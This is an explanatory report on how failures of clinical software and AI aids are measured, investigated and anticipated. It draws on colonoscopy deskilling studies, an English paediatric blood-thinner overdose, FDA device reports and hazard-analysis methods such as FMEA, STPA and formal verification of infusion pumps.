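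Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

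The date determined whether a doctor had AI on a given day, but the split between the earlier and later periods was not random, and several other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months.

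The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for age in two broad bands. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, so they could not fully adjust for that. Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were high partly by chance.

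The results on AI-on days are another reason for doubt. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, detection with AI should have been well above the original 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The shortfall could be due to chance or to the patients having fewer adenomas, which would also have lowered the rate on AI-off days.

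Budzyń and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that using AI made the doctors worse at working without it, which made AI look better by comparison in their trial and perhaps in others. That would explain why results were better on days with AI than on days without it, but not why results on days with AI were worse than before AI was introduced.

A Norwegian study from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

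| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though that estimate is uncertain and the two studies counted different growths. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last period and all were still gaining experience.

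The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the box to appear rather than lost skill. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was running.

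van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply move their effort to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. A patient whose examination falls on a day when the software is down would be no better off for knowing that the doctor's lapse was temporary.

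### From planted errors to harm in practice

The planted-error experiments found large effects, and it is tempting to read their percentages as the share of patients whom decision aids harm. But harm from wrong advice depends on several things at once:

harm per case = share of cases with wrong advice × share of those in which the clinician is misled × chance that the mistake hurts the patient

An experimenter chooses the first number and measures something close to the second. The third is missing, because there is no patient.

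The Kenyan safety review shows how much it matters how often harmful advice occurs. Harmful advice occurred in 7.8% of encounters and reached the notes in 58% of those, or 4.6% of all encounters. If an experimenter had planted harmful advice in half of the cases and the same clinicians had accepted it just as often, it would have reached the notes in 29% of cases. The share of cases ending in injury would be lower than either figure, since not every bad plan in the notes leads to a treatment, and not every bad treatment causes an injury.

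The same arithmetic helps to reconcile the Swedish trial, MASAI, with the British eye-tracking experiment, in which the AI lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points for cancers it had missed. Nearly a quarter of the examinations in that experiment contained such a cancer. If the software missed a cancer in one of every 1,000 examinations in real screening, and radiologists were misled to the same degree, they would overlook about three extra cancers per 10,000 women. In MASAI, radiologists using the software found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than pairs of radiologists without it, even after any cancers they overlooked because of the software.

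## How do investigators establish what went wrong after an incident?

Trials and safety reviews count harm across many patients, but incident investigators have to explain how one patient was injured. By then, the device is often back in use and everyone involved knows the outcome.

In March 2020, a four-year-old girl on an English heart ward received five doses of a blood thinner over one weekend, each ten times the intended amount. A scan then showed a new bleed in her brain. *Weight-based medication errors in children* (2022) calls her Felicity and traces the dose from the specialists' emails to the syringe. The report is by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), HSSIB's predecessor.

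### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Evidence about software is easy to destroy by accident. A pump that returns to use may overwrite its log, a restart may clear the fault, and an overnight update replaces the version that was running. Investigators therefore start by taking the device out of use and copying its settings, software version and logs before anyone tries to repair it. They cannot take a hospital-wide prescribing system out of use, so they need a copy of its configuration from the day of the incident, including the drug lists, limits and default doses.

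Investigators also need to check logs against other evidence. On Felicity's ward the Wi-Fi sometimes dropped out, and HSIB found that a nurse had given a dose of the blood thinner that the system had not registered. Nurses had to sign for such doses later. Anyone who relied on the log alone could have got the time of a dose wrong or missed the dose.

Investigators should also record what the screen showed, because a stored order doesn't show how its values were entered. Felicity's order was for 15,000 units, but only the sequence of screens shows that the software filled in that number before the doctor touched the dose field.

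An interview with the operator can establish what they were trying to do and what they expected to happen. Felicity's doctor said he had worked out the right dose and meant to type it over the number on the screen. Without that interview, an investigator might have decided he couldn't do the arithmetic. HSIB still leaves open whether he forgot to edit the dose or mistyped it, although its human-factors adviser concluded that he forgot. A log of every change to the dose field could have shown which happened.

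Investigators then build a timeline that combines the logs, notes and interviews and shows any disagreements between them. One of Felicity's nurses said that someone from the pharmacy had phoned to say the dose was high but approved. The call would have reassured the nurses, but nobody had documented it, and HSIB could not establish who had made it.

Investigators then test their explanation by trying to reproduce the event. They need the same software version and settings, and a regular user working at normal speed. Hager and the Tyler operator reproduced Malfunction 54 this way after AECL's engineers had failed, so a failed attempt doesn't prove there was no fault. HSIB found that staff at Felicity's hospital and elsewhere could enter potentially fatal test doses without triggering an alert. At another hospital, a different manufacturer's system would have blocked her prescription.

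Finally, investigators search for similar events at other hospitals. If several hospitals using the same software report the same kind of overdose, the software may have contributed to what looked like one doctor's lapse.

### What an AI aid adds

If an AI aid was involved, investigators also need the model version, the exact input and the output that the clinician saw. The hospital has to store these when the aid is used, because it may not be able to recreate them later.

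The supplier may have replaced the model since the incident, so running the old scan through today's version would test a different product. The input may have changed too. Suppose a model calculates a sepsis score at 02:10. A blood result arrives at 02:40, but the record lists it under 01:50, when the nurse took the sample. Anyone who reruns the model from the record will include a blood result that the model didn't have at 02:10.

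The stored output matters most for language models, which often generate text partly at random and can give different advice for the same input. Their exact input also includes any hidden instructions from the developer and any documents the software looked up. The output a model calculated may also differ from what appeared on the screen. For example, if the cut-off is 0.50, a score of 0.48 produces no flag and the clinician sees nothing.

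Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell opposite failures apart. If a radiologist misses a fracture, the software may have failed to mark it, which suggests an omission error, or the radiologist may have rejected a correct mark, which is under-reliance. The patient's record looks the same in both cases.

### Why inquiries stop at the operator

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* point out that almost every accident involves operator error, flawed management decisions and design flaws. An inquiry that looks for operator error will therefore nearly always find it, whatever else went wrong. If the inquiry stops there, the hospital fixes only a symptom, and the same accident can happen again.

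Hindsight bias makes stopping there more tempting. Once people know the outcome, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Several of Felicity's nurses noticed that the dose was high, and one called it "whacking", but the nurses said that very ill children often received doses outside the range in the standard guide. After the bleed, the high dose looks like a warning they ignored.

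Suppose a ward gives 200 out-of-range doses a year, each with a specialist's note and a pharmacist's approval, and 199 are intended and one is a mistake. A nurse who accepts the note and the approval is right 199 times, but the inquiry examines only the mistake. To prevent the next overdose, investigators have to ask what could have distinguished that dose from the other 199.

Blaming the operator also leads to weak remedies. Suppose doctors forget to change an automatically filled dose once in 500 prescriptions. A hospital that writes 1,000 such prescriptions a year can expect two wrong doses. Retraining that halves the error rate still leaves one, while leaving the dose field empty removes the default that doctors forget to change. One hospital that HSIB visited generally filled in a low dose for the prescriber to raise, so that a prescriber who forgot would give too little of the drug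 instead of too much.

Wong (2021) writes in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* that in-depth analyses of healthcare incidents often focus on frontline error and blame. This focus also harms later investigations, because staff who expect blame have a reason not to report the next incident.

### What three methods can find

After collecting the evidence, investigators commonly search it for causes using root cause analysis, SEIPS (the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) or CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory).

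| Method | What investigators ask | What they find most easily | What they may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root cause analysis | Why did this happen, and what caused that? | A broken part, a missed step, a misleading label | Conditions that are harmless alone and dangerous together |
| SEIPS | How did working conditions shape what people did? | Workload, layout, poor equipment, lack of training | Who should have controlled the hazard |
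| CAST | Why did each controller's actions make sense at the time? | Missing feedback, gaps in responsibility | A coding fault, unless someone also tests the software |

The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Adverse Event Analysis and Intervention* (2025) describes root cause analysis and action, a version of root cause analysis that includes corrective steps, as widely used in healthcare. The weakness of asking "why" is that most answers raise several further questions. Felicity received an overdose because her doctor left the wrong number in the dose field. An investigator can ask why he didn't change it, which leads to his memory, or why the field already contained a number, which leads to the software.

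A good team will ask both questions. The hospital's investigation named the software's unsuitability for children as a root cause of the prescribing error. However, it attributed the nurses' actions to "confirmation bias", the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. That label describes what the nurses did but doesn't explain what had convinced them.

The NHS has recently replaced root cause analysis with methods based on systems thinking (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026, *From root cause analysis to systems thinking*). This approach considers how a system's structure influences behaviour (Sampson, Back and Drage, 2021, *Systems-based models for investigating patient safety incidents*). The SEIPS model, for instance, prompts investigators to look at people, tasks, tools, the organisation, the physical surroundings and outside influences such as regulation.

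HSIB used SEIPS in Felicity's case and found conditions that a chain of "whys" could easily have missed. The pharmacy used to write children's orders on pink worksheets and adults' orders on yellow ones. The new prescribing system printed both on white paper, and nothing on the sheet showed that the patient was a child. The technician who dispensed the adult syringe therefore lacked a cue that nobody had decided to remove. A SEIPS analysis can produce a long list of conditions, but the framework doesn't determine which mattered most.

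Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed CAST, a method that treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. A controller is any person, organisation or piece of software that is supposed to control the hazard. Investigators draw a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback each controller receives. For each controller, they then ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and what information made that seem reasonable. The last question concerns what HSSIB's teaching material calls "local rationality", the influence of a person's situation on their decisions.

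CAST requires evidence from managers, suppliers and regulators, but a hospital's own investigators may have no power to question them. Investigators can also invent a sensible reason for almost any action, so they need records or interviews to support each reason.

Leveson (2026) writes in *Safety-III* that industries such as aviation have cut accident rates significantly with a systems approach, and that healthcare could do the same. Aviation's record is encouraging, but aircraft, training and regulation all changed over the same decades, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the method of investigation.

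### The blood-thinner case, controller by controller

HSIB's evidence on Felicity's case is detailed enough to show how CAST works, although HSIB did not use the method itself. The hazard was a dose of blood thinner far too large for a child's weight. The hospital needed something to stop such a dose unless somebody had chosen it deliberately.

Felicity had a complex heart condition and had already had strokes and bleeding in her brain. She then developed a blood clot in her leg, so the doctors had to treat the clot without causing another bleed. Her specialists agreed by email on 100 units of dalteparin per kilogram, twice a day. The ward doctor checked the standard guide and worked out the dose:

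100 units/kg × 15.2 kg = 1,520 units

He rounded this down to 1,500 so that it would be easier to give. Then he opened the prescribing system:

1. He typed the drug's name and chose a 15,000-unit syringe from a list headed "Adult A-Z, Quick List".
2. The next screen already had 15000 in the dose field. He planned to change it to 1500.
3. The last screen required him to press "update". He did, and no warning appeared.

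The doctor expected the software to warn about a dose that didn't fit the child's weight, but the hospital had set no weight-based limit for dalteparin. The system had a dose calculator, but it needed the child's weight, which nobody had entered. The doctor had never used the calculator or heard of anyone who did.

He also typed "as per discussion with haematology" in a comment box, because nurses often queried doses when no doctor was on the ward. The plan did follow that discussion, but the number beside the comment did not.

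| Who | What they did | What made it seem reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacist | Approved the order without calculating the dose | She noticed the "15" and the comment about haematology. She was behind with her work after a distressing interruption and was checking from the pharmacy instead of the ward. |
| Nurses | Gave the whole syringe, five times | They saw the comment, the pharmacist's approval and Felicity's name on the box. After the first dose, they also knew that colleagues had given it before. |
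| Senior doctors at the weekend | Reviewed her treatment without opening the prescribing system | The emailed plan had the right dose per kilogram. They were used to paper charts and left the new system to junior doctors. |

Seven successive checks missed the error. The checks were not independent, because everyone saw the same order with the same reassuring comment. The nurse at UCSF who gave a boy 38½ tablets had also noticed that the dose was strange but trusted the people who had approved it.

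The nurse who caught the overdose was preparing dalteparin for another child on Sunday night when she saw that Felicity's box had a purple band instead of the orange one she was used to. Felicity later vomited blood. The nurse thought about the box during her break, calculated the dose and raised the alarm before the sixth injection. HSIB concluded that the overdose had contributed to the bleed. Felicity's family said she had not been able to walk or speak since that hospital stay.

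### The decisions behind the screen

A CAST analysis also examines the people higher up who decided what the doctor would see. The hospital had used the prescribing system for adults since 2012 and brought it to Felicity's ward in May 2019. It had a good reason, because the children's heart service had been reporting errors in paper prescriptions.

The team that configured the system put preset doses for adults in the quick list and made separate presets for children. It could not approve a children's preset for dalteparin because the software couldn't sensibly round doses that fell between two standard amounts, so the team expected doctors to pick a general entry for the drug instead. But the doctor's screen showed only the adult list, and he could not select a general entry.

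Staff had to rebuild the children's settings to move them from the test system to the live one, and some protections they had planned and tested were not carried over. Setting a dose limit by weight was difficult because the hospital had not decided how staff should record weights. The ward had a paper log for reporting problems, but its staff could not recall any improvement that came from it. The configuration team therefore had little feedback about how its screens worked in practice.

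The manufacturer had written a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The safety case made the hospital responsible for hazards from local configuration. A manufacturer told HSIB that a hospital using adult presets for children should cover the risk in its own safety case, but HSIB found no evidence that this hospital had done so. The manufacturer was responsible for the software and the hospital for its lists, and nobody had examined the two together for use on children.

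HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, published in May 2026, used CAST and related methods to study how hospitals buy these systems. Its investigators visited six NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, and interviewed manufacturers. The findings help explain how an unsuitable system can reach a ward, although they describe current purchasing in general and not the original purchase at Felicity's hospital.

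Trusts usually leave the choice of system to a temporary project team, which disbands once the system is running. Few staff do this twice, so by the time they learn what they should have asked for, it is too late to put it in the contract. One person said that "the only thing that mattered was the price". Some manufacturers won't share safety documents until the trust has signed the contract.

Manufacturers join the NHS's list of approved suppliers by assessing their own compliance with safety standards, and the organisation that runs the list doesn't verify their answers. But some buyers assume that any product on the list is safe. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that their responsibility ends once a hospital configures the software. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer has to approve changes to safety-critical software.

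No national body ensures that hospitals follow the safety standards. NHS England sets the standards but gets no information on whether trusts follow them. Some of its staff thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for checking, but the Commission said it could ask for the paperwork and did not enforce the standards. Each body had a plausible reason to think the task belonged to someone else. Investigators would have missed this if they had stopped asking "why" when they reached the doctor.

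### Learning from many incidents

One detailed investigation can explain how an accident happened but not how common its causes are. HSSIB searched its own and HSIB's investigations for recurring problems with electronic patient records and published its review in November 2025. It screened the summaries of 112 reports, included 63, then analysed 50 in full.

The problems arose in choosing, introducing and maintaining systems. Many had persisted for years despite national efforts to fix them. Some hospitals took a lack of complaints as a sign that a system was working, even though staff had few ways to complain. HSSIB also found that few of its past recommendations dealt with how hospitals configure and maintain their systems. Felicity's overdose came from this kind of local configuration.

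The 63 reports are 56% of the total, but record systems may contribute to a different share of incidents overall. Investigators choose cases partly for what can be learned from them, and they had not set out to examine record systems in every case.

For its 2026 report, HSSIB ran a broader search of 540,646 records from the NHS's national incident database, covering October 2023 to April 2025. It selected the 1,837 records in which staff had marked IT as involved in a medication problem or had typed "ePMA" (electronic prescribing and medicines administration). After reading these, investigators attributed 127 specifically to prescribing software.

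The search found 127 reports, about one record in 4,300, but it may have missed other cases. A nurse who reports a wrong dose may not know that a default setting caused it, and if the nurse writes only "wrong dose given", the search won't find the report. The reports it did find often had blank fields or unclear descriptions, so they revealed little about how the software had contributed.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, told HSSIB that it had received no reports about prescribing software through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme accepts reports about software only if the product counts as a medical device. Manufacturers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and many say it doesn't. The MHRA had told HSIB that the system at Felicity's hospital probably would count as one. The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence about how often prescribing software contributes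 to harm.

Hospitals can also recognise a danger long before a national alert. Staff at several hospitals recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears near it in alphabetical menus. Some patients then received penicillin-type antibiotics and had life-threatening reactions, and at least one died. A hospital pharmacist reported the problem in 2019, but NHS England didn't issue a national alert until 2025.

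Investigations also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In 2026, a committee of British children's doctors and pharmacists looked back at the response to Felicity's case and said that "nothing has materially changed" for frontline prescribers and their patients.

### What adverse event reports can show

Regulators also collect adverse event reports about devices. Investigators can use these to detect a problem that no single hospital would notice, but the reports are much less useful for measuring how often it happens.

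The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports the FDA received before and after that change.

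| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | About three years | About four years, to late 2025 |
| Reports | Seven malfunctions and one injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| Reports per year | About 3 | About 25 |

The later reports describe at least ten injured patients. Most allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI had contributed.

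Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury. Acclarent denied the allegations in both lawsuits and said that it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters published its report, and the reporters could not verify the patients' claims.

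Integra is right that the reports can't prove a cause. They don't clear the system either. The number of reports depends on several things besides safety:

reports per year = procedures per year × problems per procedure × reports per problem

Reports rose about ninefold. This could have happened without any change in safety if surgeons had used TruDi in three times as many operations each year and staff had become three times as likely to report a problem. If neither had changed, problems per operation would have risen ninefold. Reuters gives no figures for operations or reporting habits, so either explanation is possible. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

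Even a real rise in problems would not show that the AI had caused it. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most complaints concern the location of the instruments, which may depend on a different part of the system. The update could also have changed other software.

To find out whether an AI update to a surgical navigation system contributed to injuries, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version and a consistent rule for what counts as a problem. For each injury, they would need a log of the software version, whether the AI features were on, the patient's scan and the instrument position shown on the screen. Comparing that position with the injury might show whether the display was wrong. Figures from similar navigation systems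 without AI over the same years would help separate the effect of the update from a general rise in reporting.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. About 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. These figures don't measure the share of problems that AI caused, because the person reporting often can't tell whether the software was at fault.

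At least 16 of the reports claimed that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data was displayed, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. But Medtronic declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so nobody outside the company can check whether the users or the display were at fault.

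## How can these failures be found before patients are harmed?

Manufacturers and hospitals can examine a design for injuries it might cause, rather than only tracing the causes after an injury, as investigators do. There are several methods for examining a design, and each finds flaws that the others tend to miss. A hypothetical infusion pump shows the differences.

The pump gives insulin, which lowers blood sugar, to patients in hospital. Too much insulin can kill. When the laboratory reports a new blood-sugar result, the pump reads it from the patient's record, and a learned model recommends a new rate. The nurse presses "accept" or types a different rate. The pump has five flaws that nobody knows about:

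1. If the link to the record drops, the pump keeps using the last result it received.
2. The pump has no information about whether the patient is eating.
3. The screen shows the recommended change instead of the new rate, and some nurses read "+2" as a rate of 2.
4. If a new result arrives just after the nurse presses "accept", the pump can start a rate that the nurse never saw.
5. The model recommends too much insulin for patients with kidney failure, who clear insulin slowly and were rare in its training data.

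### Scoring failures one at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to healthcare from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s. A team that knows a process lists its steps and the ways each could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

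| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the record drops | Pump recommends a rate based on an old result | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The team then looks for remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest risk priority numbers. Suppose the pump blanked its recommendation whenever the latest result was more than an hour old. Nurses would notice the blank, so the detectability score might fall from 8 to 2, which would lower the risk priority number from 192 to 48.

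FMEA suits the first flaw because a data link is a component, and engineers expect components to fail. But *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the numbers are less objective than they look. Suppose the pump's clock also tends to drift by a minute, which puts slightly wrong times in the chart. This is minor but frequent and hard to notice, so the team scores it 3 × 8 × 8, or 192, the same as the link failure, which could kill someone. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the link's number rises to 216 and the clock's to 256, so the clock becomes the higher priority.

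This happens because the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the scale Shebl and colleagues describe, an occurrence score of 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. If a failure became roughly nine times as frequent, its risk priority number would therefore rise by only an eighth. Teams still multiply the scores. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, for example, multiplies them and describes the result as allowing objective comparison.

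The list of failures can also be incomplete, and even a few incident reports can reveal a gap. Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English teaching hospitals analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports. The teams had listed the kind of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of.

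FMEA also considers failures one at a time. A dropped link or a broken bedside meter may do little harm alone, because nurses can still get a current blood sugar reading from whichever one works. If both fail, nurses have only an old reading. A team that had listed 200 failures would need another 19,900 rows to consider every pair.

### Finding hazards when nothing has broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Nancy Leveson developed it from the same theory of accidents as CAST. A team first defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the insulin pump, one loss is a death from low blood sugar, and the hazard is that a patient receives more insulin than they need.

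The team then draws the control loop. The pump recommends a rate, the nurse accepts or changes it, the pump delivers insulin, and the patient's blood sugar responds. The pump and the nurse then receive the laboratory result showing that response. For each action in the loop, the team asks four questions about when it could be dangerous. The table applies these questions to the nurse's acceptance of a new rate.

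| Test | Unsafe action |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The nurse does not accept a lower rate when blood sugar is falling |
| Given wrongly | The nurse accepts a higher rate for a patient who has stopped eating |
| Wrong time or order | The nurse accepts a rate just as a new result changes the recommendation |
| Wrong duration | The nurse accepts a higher rate to cover a meal and leaves it running afterwards |

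Next, the team asks how each unsafe action could happen. In the second row, a patient on tube feeding has a high blood-sugar result at 10:00. At 10:10 a nurse stops the feed, as the rules require before a scan. At 10:20 the pump recommends a higher insulin rate based on the 10:00 result, and a colleague accepts it. The patient's blood sugar then falls dangerously because no food is coming in.

Every component worked in this case. The result was accurate and recent, the pump delivered the rate it displayed, and stopping the feed was correct. But the loop had no path for information about the feed to reach the pump. An FMEA team could have found this hazard only by listing a correct action as a failure. Once the hazard is known, the pump could display a question about food before recommending an increase.

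Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine at a large public hospital. The machine takes X-ray images during treatment, typically every 3 to 6 seconds, and adjusts the beam to follow a moving tumour. Across 21 control actions, the researchers found 108 unsafe actions and 595 scenarios that could cause them.

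In one unsafe action, a radiation therapist loads a patient's treatment plan without entering tracking settings for that patient. The therapist may believe the default settings are suitable, or a colleague may have worked out better ones and recorded them in the wrong place. The machine then works as designed but follows the tumour poorly or keeps pausing the beam. In response, the hospital planned to test how much the settings affect tracking, write guidance on choosing them, and find a better way to record changes.

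STPA does not estimate how likely or severe a scenario is, so to choose among the 595, the clinical staff rated how interesting each one was. They gave weight to scenarios that were new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. The team pursued 61. Hindmarsh and colleagues say that these priorities do not carry over to other departments. They estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for a similar analysis.

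In a second radiotherapy analysis, *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) identified 496 unsafe actions among 119 control actions. Most came from how people and software interacted rather than from a system failure. The team looked for remedies for the 239 that existing checks might not catch. The total depends on how finely a team divides the work into actions, so the larger total here doesn't mean this system is more dangerous than the other one. Foote and colleagues were changing their procedures while treating their first patients, so they could not measure whether the analysis had reduced errors.

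### Watching people use the device

The third flaw depends on how nurses read the screen, so the most direct way to find it is to watch them. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the FDA recognises IEC 62366-1, the international standard for this work. The FDA's own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), describes the final test before a device goes on sale.

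The manufacturer recruits at least 15 people from each distinct user group, normally excluding its own employees. It gives them the same training as real users, then waits from an hour to several days, because people forget what they learned. The participants then carry out the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, including tasks that arise only in rare, dangerous situations. Observers record use errors and close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time.

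For the insulin pump, one task might involve a patient on 4 units an hour who has just stopped eating and needs less insulin. The pump has no data on food intake and recommends "+2". A nurse who misreads this as a rate of 2 will accept it, thinking it halves the dose, and the pump will raise the rate to 6. The task combines the second and third flaws, and a manufacturer is much more likely to include it if it has already done an STPA.

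If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that a test with *n* users will reveal it at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* users avoid the problem. If a problem affects 5% of users, the chance that at least one person in a 15-person test encounters it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

| Users affected | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | With 45 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
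| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14% | 36% | 299 |
| 5% | 54% | 90% | 59 |
| 10% | 79% | 99% | 29 |

A test with 15 nurses would probably miss a misreading that affects 1% of nurses. If 5,000 nurses later used the pump, about 50 would misread it.

The FDA supports its minimum of 15 participants with a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random samples of 15 of them found an average of 97% of the software's known problems, and no sample found fewer than 90%. But the known problems are presumably the ones that somebody had run into, so these percentages leave out any problem too rare to affect the 60 users. A high average can also hide low detection rates for the rarest problems, which may be the most dangerous.

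The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that every user is equally likely to have the problem. The FDA points out that this likelihood varies with people's skills, experience and working conditions. Slides from the National Academies suggest that testing 45 to 90 participants, with thorough interviews, has a decent chance of revealing critical use errors, and that a study with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

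The FDA wants manufacturers to find out why errors happen rather than estimate how often. In one of its hypothetical examples, three test participants start flushing a pump's tubing while it is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they say the screen confused them, and so do two participants who made no error. If a test reveals a dangerous error, the manufacturer has to show that its fix works, even if the fix is only more training or a clearer manual.

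### Searching the software

Watching nurses is unlikely to reveal the fourth flaw. Suppose the pump takes 50 milliseconds to store a rate after the nurse presses "accept", and a blood-sugar result that arrives during that time replaces the number. If results arrive once an hour at random moments, the chance that any one press will trigger the fault is:

0.05 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds = 1 in 72,000

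A tester who pressed "accept" 1,000 times would have about a 1.4% chance of triggering the fault. If the test script always waited for a result before pressing the button, the chance could be zero. But 500 pumps, each with 24 presses a day, would trigger the fault about once every six days. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss timing faults. Testers usually check that each input gives the right output, while this fault depends on when two inputs arrive.

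Testers are more likely to trigger the fault if they deliberately change the timing. If they send the pump a new result every second, one press in 20 will fall within the 50 milliseconds. They also need to compare the rate the pump delivers with the rate the nurse saw, because nothing on the pump indicates an error. Random-input tests can be used on the keypad in a similar way. A computer enters thousands of key sequences that a person might never try. Such a test could plausibly have found the leading-zeros fault in the Ivenix pump.

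Static analysis examines the code without running it. The software in a modern pump can exceed 100,000 lines, according to the FDA, so human reviewers cannot follow every path through it. An analysis program replaces actual values, such as a rate of 4, with symbols that stand for any possible value and looks for paths that lead to an error. It might find, for example, that a long drug name would overflow the memory reserved for it and overwrite the infusion rate stored next to it. Some of these programs also look for race conditions such as the fourth flaw. In its *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers*, the FDA offered to run static analysis on manufacturers' software.

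FDA investigators used static analysis on a medical device that had failed in use, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* (2011). The device's 200,000 lines of code contained 118 bugs that the manufacturer knew about from complaints. The analysis detected 82 of these, missed the other 36 (about 31%), and found another 45 that nobody had reported. An executive at the company that sells the analysis program wrote the article, which does not give the number of false warnings. Reviewers who receive too many may start to dismiss them, as nurses do with alarms.

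Formal checking goes further by trying to prove that software always obeys a stated rule. In *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) checked the roughly 2,000 lines of code that handled number entry in a real infusion pump. They translated the code into mathematical logic and used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. One rule was that whenever a user presses the decimal point, the pump must either register it or show an error.

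The proof failed. The pump did not allow decimals in numbers of 100 or more, so once the display reached 100, it ignored the decimal point without a warning. It handled each further digit by multiplying the displayed number by ten and adding the digit. For a nurse entering 100.1, this gave:

10 × 100 + 1 = 1001

The researchers found four defects in all and reproduced them on the pump itself.

| Keys pressed | What the pump did |
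| --- | --- |
| 100.1 | Registered 1001, with no warning |
| 200.1 | Displayed "HIGH", although the limit was 1,200 |
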